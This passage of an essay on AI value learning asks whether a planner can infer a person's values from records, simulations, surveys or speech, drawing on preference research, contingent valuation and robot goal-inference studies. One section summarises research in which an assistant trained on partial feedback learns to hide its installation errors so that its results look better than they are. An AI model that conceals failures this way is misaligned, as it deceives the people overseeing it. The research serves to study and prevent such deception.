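Even a perfect simulation would reproduce Maria's blind spots along with her values. Byrnes and John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, disagree about whether a system could use her values without her blind spots. Wentworth expects advanced systems to have concepts that people lack but could understand, as someone from a desert tribe could understand snow if they saw it. He thinks it should then be fairly straightforward to model how people would reason about those concepts or value them.

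Byrnes replies with the example of an *em*, an emulated mind that runs on a computer. Suppose he had never heard of ems, and a stranger asked his permission to make some. He would have to decide whether he cared about their welfare. He would look for analogies, perhaps read some philosophy, and above all notice which thoughts made him care. Byrnes thinks engineers could build a machine that reasoned this way by giving it humanlike drives. But if they could make it apply moral intuitions to new cases as people do, they would arguably have solved the whole safety problem.

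Wentworth answers that the machine could work out what value people would place on an em from a good enough model of human reasoning, without having such drives itself. He expects, without much confidence, that the source of human values forms a natural unit within human thought, and that a system could connect it to a better picture of the world. He wants this because people who are clear about their values can still approve a bad plan. In his example, someone designs a cheap fusion generator and never thinks to ask whether anyone could turn it into a bomb.

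Byrnes doubts that people use different mental activities to decide whether to care about ems than to make sense of any other confusing topic, or even to prove a theorem. If he is right, the model of human values would have to be a simulation of a whole person. The system around it would be unnecessary if that person never wanted anything bad or stupid, and might be unable to recognize when they did. Byrnes suggests improving the generator by training inventors better and using teams that look for unintended consequences, and points out that no AI will be omniscient either. Wentworth replies that a system able to design machines far beyond human understanding also needs a superhuman ability to notice what is wrong with them.

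Byrnes's dilemma doesn't seem to cover the inventor in Wentworth's example, who wants nothing bad but doesn't know about the bomb. A system that knew about it could tell her. So when a person's judgment depends on a missing fact, we can separate her values from her other reasoning fairly well. This is harder with the em, because even a complete description of the computer wouldn't show whether deleting a copy is more like killing someone or deleting a file. A person who answers that question is partly deciding what she cares about.

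The split town raises both kinds of question. Maria may underestimate how noisy the streets are while the night half of the town sleeps. Predictions from a better world model could correct that mistake, but they couldn't settle whether two populations who hardly ever meet are still one community. Even to correct the mistake, someone has to choose which facts to give her and in what order, and that choice may affect her verdict.

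### When the question affects the answer

Psychologists have found that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, and that the way of asking affects the result. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published experiments with pairs of bets like this one:

- a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1
- a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2

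Both bets are worth about $3.95 on average. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. In the first experiment, 73 percent of participants did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet. People seem to set a price by starting with the size of the prize and adjusting too little for the odds, but they seem to pay more attention to the odds when they choose. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding, but they found the same reversals when people played for real money.

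A perfect simulator could predict both the choices and the prices, but there may be no further fact about which bet these people really preferred. Christiano suspects something similar is true of human wants in general. He thinks enough progress in cognitive science might reveal what a person wants, but that we are much more likely to learn that our question "wasn't well defined."

Lichtenstein and Slovic later wrote that people are especially likely to construct their preferences when the options are unfamiliar, when their values conflict, or when they have to express feelings as numbers. The split town is unfamiliar to Maria and makes her weigh rent against company. If the planner asked her how many dollars a shared day is worth, she would also have to express a feeling as a number.

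Still, a judgment can be predictable before anyone has formed it. Few people have ever worked out 34 × 21, but almost everyone who does so carefully gets 714, whichever method they use. The plan to cut off the town's drinking water seems similar, since people would reject it however someone explained it. With the two bets, people's answers depend on how the question is asked. A planner needs to know whether the split town is more like the water plan or the two bets.

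### Experiences that change the judge

The philosopher L. A. Paul gives another reason to doubt that there is a verdict to predict. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she imagines that you have a chance to become a vampire. Your friends who have done it say they love it and that no human can understand what it's like. Her real-life examples include having a first child. Such an experience teaches people something they couldn't have learned otherwise, and it can change what they care about. People who haven't had the experience therefore can't judge its value by imagining it, and their current preferences may not last.

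Simulating Maria's next five years to see what she thinks then wouldn't avoid this problem. It would produce one verdict from a Maria who doesn't know what the split town is like and another from a Maria whom it has changed. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman has argued that later gladness isn't always a good reason to make a choice. Someone who had a child very young may be glad because she loves that child, even if it would have been better to wait. Similarly, Maria might be glad of the split town because of friends she made in the night half, though she would have made other friends without it.

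Paul suggests that people facing such choices can ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become. Maria could answer that question now, although a no would show only that she doesn't want to find out. Paul also accepts that some unfamiliar outcomes are easy to judge, since nobody needs to live through a shark attack to know it would be bad. So Paul's argument applies mainly to plans that could turn out well or badly, and the split town seems to be one of them.

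### Ideal advisors and stable verdicts

Some philosophers decide whose response counts by appealing to an *idealized advisor*, a version of the person who has full information and makes no errors of reasoning. In 1986 Peter Railton gave the example of Lonnie, a traveler who feels ill and craves milk. He is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to drink clear fluids. Railton asks what the advisor would want for the actual person because the advisor may want different things for himself. For example, a Maria who already knew everything would have no use for a library, but might still want the actual Maria to have one.

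An advisor who had experienced every life Maria might lead could perhaps overcome Paul's problem. In the mid-1990s, David Sobel and Connie Rosati separately questioned whether one person could experience all those lives and compare them fairly. Thirty years in the split town would affect how the advisor experienced an ordinary town afterward, and living in the ordinary town first might lead her to a different comparison. If she forgot each life before starting the next, she would need some other way to recall what it was like. Whoever constructs the advisor therefore has to choose an order and a way of remembering, just as the planner has to choose settings for its simulation.

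It may be better to keep several reasonable procedures and look for verdicts that all of them support. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, proposed something similar in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He wanted a machine to work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. The machine would then be guided by those wants where they converged.

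Without the ten-minute reactions, the planner has eight of its sixteen simulations left. Suppose Maria welcomes the lower rent and shorter trip in all eight, but supports the whole plan in only five. Then the planner has a stable verdict on the rent and the trip, but not on the whole plan. Someone still has to decide which procedures are reasonable, but doesn't have to pick the best one.

All the procedures can still agree on a wrong answer if they rely on the same model of Maria. A simulated Maria with k = 0 will approve of an assistant that accepts invitations in her name, no matter what anyone tells her or how long she thinks about it. The planner should therefore repeat the simulations with other models that fit the record.

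Models that fit all ten years of records could predict different responses to the shared day under every procedure, and telling the real Maria about the plan might be the only way to find out which model is right.

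## Whether language or explicit feedback is indispensable

The planner could describe the split town to the real Maria in a few sentences. She has never seen such a town, but she would understand the description because familiar words can describe things that don't exist. Her assistant could also ask how she would feel about software accepting invitations in her name without checking with her. The weight k cancels out of every ordinary choice she has made, but her answer would depend heavily on it.

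This is the main reason to think language is indispensable. A past choice is always between options that somebody had, while a question can be about an option that nobody has had. People who find this persuasive may hold any of three views:

- Language is strictly necessary. Without words, no learner could find out how people would judge some unprecedented options.
- Language is only cheaper. A learner could find out in other ways, but they would take much more time, money or risk.
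- Explicit feedback is necessary, but it doesn't have to be verbal. For example, people could watch a simulated evening in the split town and press a button to accept or reject it.

The difference matters to anyone building a machine that learns from video. If words are necessary, the machine has to understand language before anyone can trust it to judge new plans. If people only need some way to give feedback, a good simulator and two buttons might be enough.

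Environmental economists have had to rely for decades on what people say, because some of the things they want to value have almost no observable effect on behavior.

### A wilderness nobody visits

Someone who hikes in a canyon every summer shows that she values it by spending time and money to get there. In 1967 the economist John Krutilla argued that such use is only part of a canyon's value. According to Resources for the Future's *"Conservation Reconsidered" Turns 50* (2017), he argued that people may also value a unique landscape simply because it exists, or because they want to keep the option of enjoying it later. Economists call the value of mere existence *non-use* or *passive-use* value.

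A woman who never intends to visit the canyon may buy the same food, live in the same flat and take the same holidays whether a dam there would upset her deeply or not at all. The canyon's existence doesn't depend on any of these choices, so it cancels out when she compares her options, as the shared day does. She might give money to a campaign against the dam, but she might also care a great deal and give nothing because her gift would hardly affect the result.

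This became a question for the courts after March 1989, when the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil into Prince William Sound in Alaska. Resources for the Future's *Assessing Damages from the Valdez Oil Spill* points out that people valued the Sound's scenery and wildlife even if they had never been there and never planned to go. McFadden, who had worked on the BART forecast, and two other economists estimated the direct losses from missed recreation at about $4 million. *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003) describes a survey that the state of Alaska paid for. The researchers interviewed a national sample of households and estimated that Americans would have paid about $3 billion, or about $30 per household, to avoid another such spill. That total is about 750 times the estimate for recreation.

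The two estimates measure different things, so both could be right. But if the survey was even roughly right, an observer who watched only visitors' behavior would have missed nearly all the harm the survey measured.

The US government asked a panel of experts led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow whether to trust such surveys. In the *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993) say that passive-use value seems to leave "neither obvious nor even subtle behavioral trails". They knew of no method except surveys that could measure it, but they took the problems with surveys seriously. In one study, people were willing to pay as much on average to save 2,000 birds from oil-filled ponds as to save 200,000. Critics concluded that people were paying for the *warm glow* of supporting a good cause. Defenders replied that the researchers had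 described 2,000 birds as much less than 1 percent of the population and 200,000 as about 2 percent, which may have made the two programs sound alike.

Small changes in wording can also affect answers. People are less likely to agree that the government should forbid something than that it should not allow it, though the two mean the same thing. On most questions about attitudes, close to a quarter of people choose "don't know" when interviewers offer it but give an opinion otherwise.

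Interpreting what people say, like interpreting what they do, requires normative assumptions. Arrow and colleagues refuse to accept whatever people say because they don't know how to reason about values without assuming some rationality. They therefore expect people to be willing to pay more to prevent a larger harm, and they distrust a survey in which people aren't.

The panel set demanding conditions for trusting a survey. Interviewers should talk to a random sample of people, preferably face to face, and describe the damage and the proposed program accurately. They should remind people of similar places that remain unharmed and of other things they could do with their money. People should be free not to answer, and those who do should explain their answers. Researchers should check that people understood and believed the description, because someone who expects the damage to be worse than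 described is answering a different question from the one asked.

Arrow and colleagues also recommend asking people to vote yes or no on a program with a stated cost, instead of asking for the most they would pay. Most people have voted on public spending but have never put a price on a coastline, and an open question lets them make a point by naming an enormous sum they won't have to pay. If a planner asked about the split town in the same way, Maria would only have to say whether she would vote for the plan, without deciding how many dollars a shared day is worth.

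The panel concluded that surveys meeting these conditions can be a "starting point" for a court, which would then hear arguments about how much to adjust the figures. It compared the problem to predicting demand for a product that no company has made yet, where surveys are better at comparing products than at predicting how much people will pay for each.

Economists still disagree about this. Conversable Economist's *Contingent Valuation and the Deepwater Horizon Spill* (2018) lists two articles with opposing titles. Richard Carson called contingent valuation surveys a practical alternative when there are no prices, while Jerry Hausman (an economist, not the philosopher Daniel Hausman) thought they had gone "From Dubious to Hopeless". Both sides had clients, since Alaska had commissioned Carson's study and Exxon had organized researchers to oppose the method. A defense of the surveys in the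 magazine Choices (1993) argues that the only reasons to ignore passive-use value are practical, because economic theory gives good reasons to include it. This seems right to me as a matter of theory, but a court still needs a figure for that value to include it in damages.

### How much people overstate

When people can actually pay for something, researchers can compare what people say they would pay with what people do pay. Arrow and colleagues describe a study of two Montana rivers where rare fish spawn. It asked one group whether they would donate to keep enough water in the rivers, and gave a similar group the chance to donate. More people said they would give than actually gave, but the actual donations were about as large as the hypothetical ones.

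*Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* (Atozou, Tamini and colleagues, 2019) combines 462 such comparisons from 87 studies. In the median comparison, people said they would pay 1.41 times what they or others actually paid. The mean was 2.11 because a minority of studies found very large exaggerations.

Researchers have several ways to reduce the gap. With *cheap talk*, they warn people that most people overstate what they would pay. With *certainty correction*, they ask people how sure they are and may treat a hesitant yes as a no. They can also try to establish *consequentiality*, meaning that people believe their answers will influence a real decision. Atozou and colleagues found a median ratio of 1.08 and an average of 1.42 in studies that used a correction, compared with a median of 1.58 and an average of 2.52 in studies that did not.

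Some of this difference may arise because researchers who use corrections are also more careful in other ways. But *Understanding hypothetical bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) took account of other differences among 131 studies and also found that all three techniques significantly reduced the gap. *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias* (2019), a review of 67 studies, puts the average effect of cheap talk at about 20 percent. Certainty correction is more flexible because researchers can choose how sure a person must be for a yes to count (*Adjusting and Calibrating Elicited Values Based on Follow-up Certainty Questions*, 2023), but their choice can affect the result.

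*Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* reports that people exaggerate what they would pay for consumer goods by only 21 percent on average. It also finds that they exaggerate more with indirect methods, such as inferring a price from their choices among imaginary products, than when asked directly. Making a hypothetical question look more like ordinary shopping therefore doesn't necessarily make the answers more accurate.

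Suppose Maria tells her assistant that a plan would have to save her 12 extra hours before she would let it accept invitations in her name. Taken literally, her answer means k is 12. The plan that saves 10 hours beats the familiar one only if k is below 7, so the assistant should reject it. If people overstate hours as they overstate money, dividing by the uncorrected median of 1.58 gives a k of 7.6, and the assistant should still reject the plan, but dividing by the uncorrected average of 2.52 gives 4.8, and it should accept. Her answer gives the assistant evidence about k that her ordinary choices didn't contain, though it isn't precise enough to settle whether to accept the plan.

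These ratios come from cases where researchers could arrange a real payment. Nobody can check how much people overstate the value of a coastline they will never visit, because their behavior doesn't show what it is worth to them. Applying the ratios there means assuming that people overstate its value by about as much as they do in cases researchers can check.

### Showing instead of telling

If a planner can show people an outcome, it may not need to describe it in words. Skalse and colleagues showed that if someone follows the noisy-choice formula, unlimited comparisons by her reveal how she values possible sequences of events relative to each other. She can make these comparisons by pressing a button. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) points out that this result assumes she sees everything that happens.

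A simulator could extend this to events that can't happen yet. Maria could compare a simulated week in the split town with one in the present town. If the simulations were complete and she could take everything in, her answers would reveal how much she values the shared day. So language isn't strictly necessary when people can fully see and understand a plan.

But some features of a plan are hard to show. A silent video of software accepting an invitation looks the same whether or not Maria agreed to it the day before, and k is about whether the software had her permission.

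Lang and colleagues study what a machine learns from people who see only part of the events they judge. In their example, an assistant installs software for a user who sees only a log of what happened. The assistant can hide error messages, so an empty log may mean either that the installation failed and the assistant hid the error, or that it never tried. If the user prefers an empty log to an error message because she underestimates the chance of a hidden failure, the assistant learns to hide its failures.

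They prove that, under certain conditions, if a machine's training on such feedback doesn't account for what people can't see, the machine will make its results look better than they are, waste effort on looking good, or both. They compare this wasted effort to a doctoral student spending a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work, which informs her supervisor but leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

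A machine could try to correct for this by modeling what the person believes about the part she doesn't see. Suppose Maria watches the silent video and thinks there is an even chance that she gave permission and forgot. If an invitation she agreed to is worth a, then one she didn't agree to is worth a − k, and her rating reflects the average:

½a + ½(a − k) = a − ½k

She gives the same rating when a is 4 and k is 0 as when a is 10 and k is 12. Even if the machine has an exact model of her beliefs, no number of ratings of this video will distinguish the two cases. Lang and colleagues prove more generally that unlimited feedback sometimes determines the right values, but sometimes leaves enough ambiguity to make a machine behave very badly.

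Their experiments were small and used a simulated person whose beliefs the program knew. Taking those beliefs into account led to the best behavior in three of four cases where the usual method had failed, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. They also suggest letting people question the machine about what they can't see. A caption saying "without her permission" would solve the problem with Maria's video, but it relies on language.

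Explicit feedback is enough without language for things a simulator can show, such as a noisy street or a dark evening. It works less well for promises, reasons and permission. We could invent a wordless signal for permission, such as a red border around the video, but Maria would have to learn what the border meant, and it would then work much like a word.

### A robot in the kitchen

Even when someone's actions could reveal what they want, their words may reveal it sooner. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a robot that helps someone cook. Its method, BALI, combines what the person does with what they say they would like, such as "something sweet and healthy". The robot can also ask a question when it is uncertain enough to justify interrupting.

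They ran 967 simulations in which a simulated person made one of 30 recipes, taking turns with the robot. In some runs the robot had a list of the recipes, and in others it had to come up with possible dishes itself. The table gives the average number of unnecessary steps the robot added to recipes that took about 23 steps.

| What the robot used | Without a list of recipes | With a list of recipes |
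|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 11.8 | 2.1 |
| Words only | 13.1 | 6.2 |
| Both | 4.9 | 1.9 |
| Both, and questions | 4.1 | 1.6 |

When the robot had a list of recipes, it did almost as well by only watching the person as by watching and listening. Without a list, it made more than twice as many mistakes when it only watched as when it also listened. This fits the idea that actions are good evidence for choosing among known goals, while words help more when the learner doesn't know what the possible goals are. Asking questions also helped. Without a list, the robot identified the dish correctly 58 percent of the time from actions and words, and 75 percent of the time when it could also ask questions, about two per meal.

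The comparison in the table is imperfect because the robot used different methods in the two actions-only cases. Without a list, it used a language model to judge which actions were likely, so even this version depended on what people have written about cooking. The words-only robot also didn't plan ahead the way BALI did, which may account for some of its mistakes.

The simulated cooks never made mistakes or changed their minds. Ghose and colleagues also tried the robot with three people from their research group, who had to say their actions aloud so that it could follow them. The recipes were new only to the robot, since people have made pasta and smoothies many times. The study is therefore evidence that language makes it easier to learn what someone wants, but it doesn't show whether language is necessary for judging something that nobody has tried.

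### What people have already written

A machine that had read enough might not need to ask Maria anything. Armstrong makes this argument about the normative assumptions a learner needs to separate wants from mistakes. Russell had questioned whether separating them is much of a problem in practice. He cited a game that the chess champion Garry Kasparov won against the computer Deep Blue in 1997, and argued that it would be ridiculous to think Kasparov had been trying to lose and had won by mistake.

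Armstrong agreed about Kasparov, but replied that he himself had sometimes tried to lose to his young daughter at chess without making it obvious, and had failed because she missed the opportunities he gave her. The moves alone don't show whether a player is trying to win. We judge that from the context, and we need to know why a prize of $700,000 matters more than the same amount in Monopoly money.

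Armstrong then tested GPT-3, a language model much weaker than today's. He described a poor queen move by Kasparov and asked whether Kasparov really wanted to win. GPT-3 answered yes when the opponent was Deep Blue and there was a large prize, but when the opponent was a daughter he wanted to encourage, it answered that he probably cared more about her enjoying the game. Armstrong concluded that language models have learned many of the assumptions people use to interpret each other, because people's writing is full of them.

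This is a good answer to the worry that a learner has no way to choose among explanations of behavior. It also shows that a machine can depend on language without asking for new feedback. In Maria's case, a language model could replace the two engineers' arbitrary assumptions about k with an estimate based on what people have written about secretaries, forged signatures and meddling relatives. But that estimate would be for people in general, and Maria may be unusual.

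A commenter on Armstrong's argument doubted that text is such a good source of evidence about people's goals. People rarely write down what someone did together with the goal behind it, and when they do, they often leave something out, because goals are hard to put into words. Armstrong himself warns that a model may use the phrase "human flourishing" sensibly in text without applying it correctly to the world. Nobody has a definition of "human" or "flourishing" that covers every future situation.

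### The plucked chicken

In 2026 Armstrong illustrated this warning with an old story. Plato supposedly defined a human as a featherless biped, and Diogenes held up a plucked chicken in response. Everyone present could see that it wasn't human, so the definition was wrong.

Armstrong retold the story without mentioning a chicken. In his version, a scientist defines humans by their upright stature and lack of natural clothing. One listener grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and says the fellow isn't a real human, because he is small, pale and a bit stupid. Another listener answers that the fellow fits the definition and that excluding him would be wrong. Armstrong asked Anthropic's language model Claude who was right.

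Claude sided with the second listener and argued that the fellow was human. It noticed the similarity to the story of Diogenes and suggested that the first listener should have used a plucked bird, but it never considered that the fellow might be a plucked bird.

This was a single question to one model, and Armstrong admits that the wording was misleading. He thinks most people who heard only those features would also have taken the fellow for a human. Someone in the room would have seen the beak, but a reader learns of it only if the description mentions it. A commenter suggested that the model had too little information and that a system with a camera would do better. Armstrong replied that describing a new scene correctly is itself an unsolved problem.

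The split town also has more than one accurate description. A planner could tell Maria that people would share buildings more efficiently and save a third of their rent, or that half the people she now meets in the street would be asleep whenever she was awake. Armstrong says that much of the skill of judging a new situation is choosing which features are central, so a planner that chooses badly may determine Maria's answer before she gives it.

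If the planner doesn't mention the loss of the shared day and Maria doesn't think of it, her answer won't reflect how much she values it, just as her choices didn't. Consulting her has an advantage over relying on records because she could ask a good question, but only if something in the description makes her suspicious. An optimizer that searches for plans people will approve might also find plans that merely sound good, just as the assistant in Lang and colleagues' example found that hiding errors looked good.

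Pictures and words tend to leave out different things. A simulated evening would show Maria empty streets that a planner might not have thought to mention, and she could learn from a description that the arrangement was permanent. Using both would give her a better chance of noticing what matters.

### Speech as another choice

A defender of learning from behavior can reply that speaking is behavior too. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* makes this precise by treating every kind of evidence about what a person wants as a choice from a set of alternatives, each of which stands for something the machine might do. Someone who demonstrates a task chooses among all the ways of moving. Someone who pushes a robot's arm chooses among possible pushes, each of which stands for a changed path. Someone who speaks chooses among things they could have said, and each remark stands for all the actions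 that fit it, each equally likely.

The noisy-choice formula then applies to speech. Suppose the assistant could ask first and follow the familiar plan, worth 3, or accept invitations without asking, worth 10 − k. Maria can say "ask me first", which means the familiar plan, or "do what you like", which could mean either one, so it is worth their average, 6.5 − ½k. The formula gives her a 92 percent chance of saying "ask me first" if k is 12, and a 27 percent chance if k is 5. Her saying it is therefore about 3.4 times as likely if k is 12 as if k is 5, which is slightly more evidence than the assistant got from her 20 refusals to answer for colleagues.

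Lang and colleagues treat button presses as a special case of the same model. On this view, whether behavior is enough depends partly on how "behavior" is defined. It can reveal k if it includes remarks and ratings, as Russell thinks it should, but not if it includes only what people did without saying anything about it, as in the town's records.

The disagreement is about evidence as well as definitions. The calculation works because the assistant interprets "ask me first" as referring to a plan Maria has never faced. Someone had to supply that interpretation, or the assistant had to learn it from people who use the words. A record of flats and jobs contains nothing that refers to such a plan. Even if we call the remark a choice, it is a different kind of evidence from the choice of a flat.

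Explicit feedback is also limited. The twenty yes-or-no decisions about the town allow more than a million plans. Maria would need about six years to rate them all at one a minute, eight hours a day. The machine therefore has to predict most ratings from a few, and a feature that never varies among the plans she rates will again cancel out. Asking has the advantage that the planner can wait until its search has found a promising plan and then ask about that one.

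Words can cover many more cases at once than observed behavior can. "Never act in my name without asking" applies to every invitation, contract and petition the assistant will come across. But Maria may have had only invitations in mind, and she may not want the assistant to wait for an answer if her flat is on fire. Someone still has to work out which rule she meant, just as with rules that people follow without stating them.

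Another objection to relying on language is that people often judge new situations without it. Even before they can talk, infants seem to expect people to have goals. Armstrong cites Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how experts make decisions. In one of Klein's best-known cases, a fire commander was fighting what seemed to be an ordinary kitchen fire. When he and his crew drew back to the living room, it was hotter and quieter than he expected. He felt uneasy and ordered his men out. Moments later the floor collapsed, because the fire was in the basement. At the time, he couldn't explain how he had known to leave.

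Armstrong thinks people often notice in this way that a situation is new, and that written examples of moral reasoning are more useful for the next step, weighing the relevant ideas against each other. Similarly, people can improve their social skills by reading but can't learn them from books alone. If he is right, a machine trained on text could be good at discussing a well-described problem but bad at noticing when a description leaves something out.

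This is a reason to doubt what people say about unfamiliar plans, but it doesn't make the old records any more informative. The commander's skill helped because he was standing in the burning house. Maria might tell the planner that she wouldn't mind living in the night half, then spend one evening under the street lamps and realize that she would. A trial evening could reveal that if whatever bothers her about the plan shows up in a single evening.
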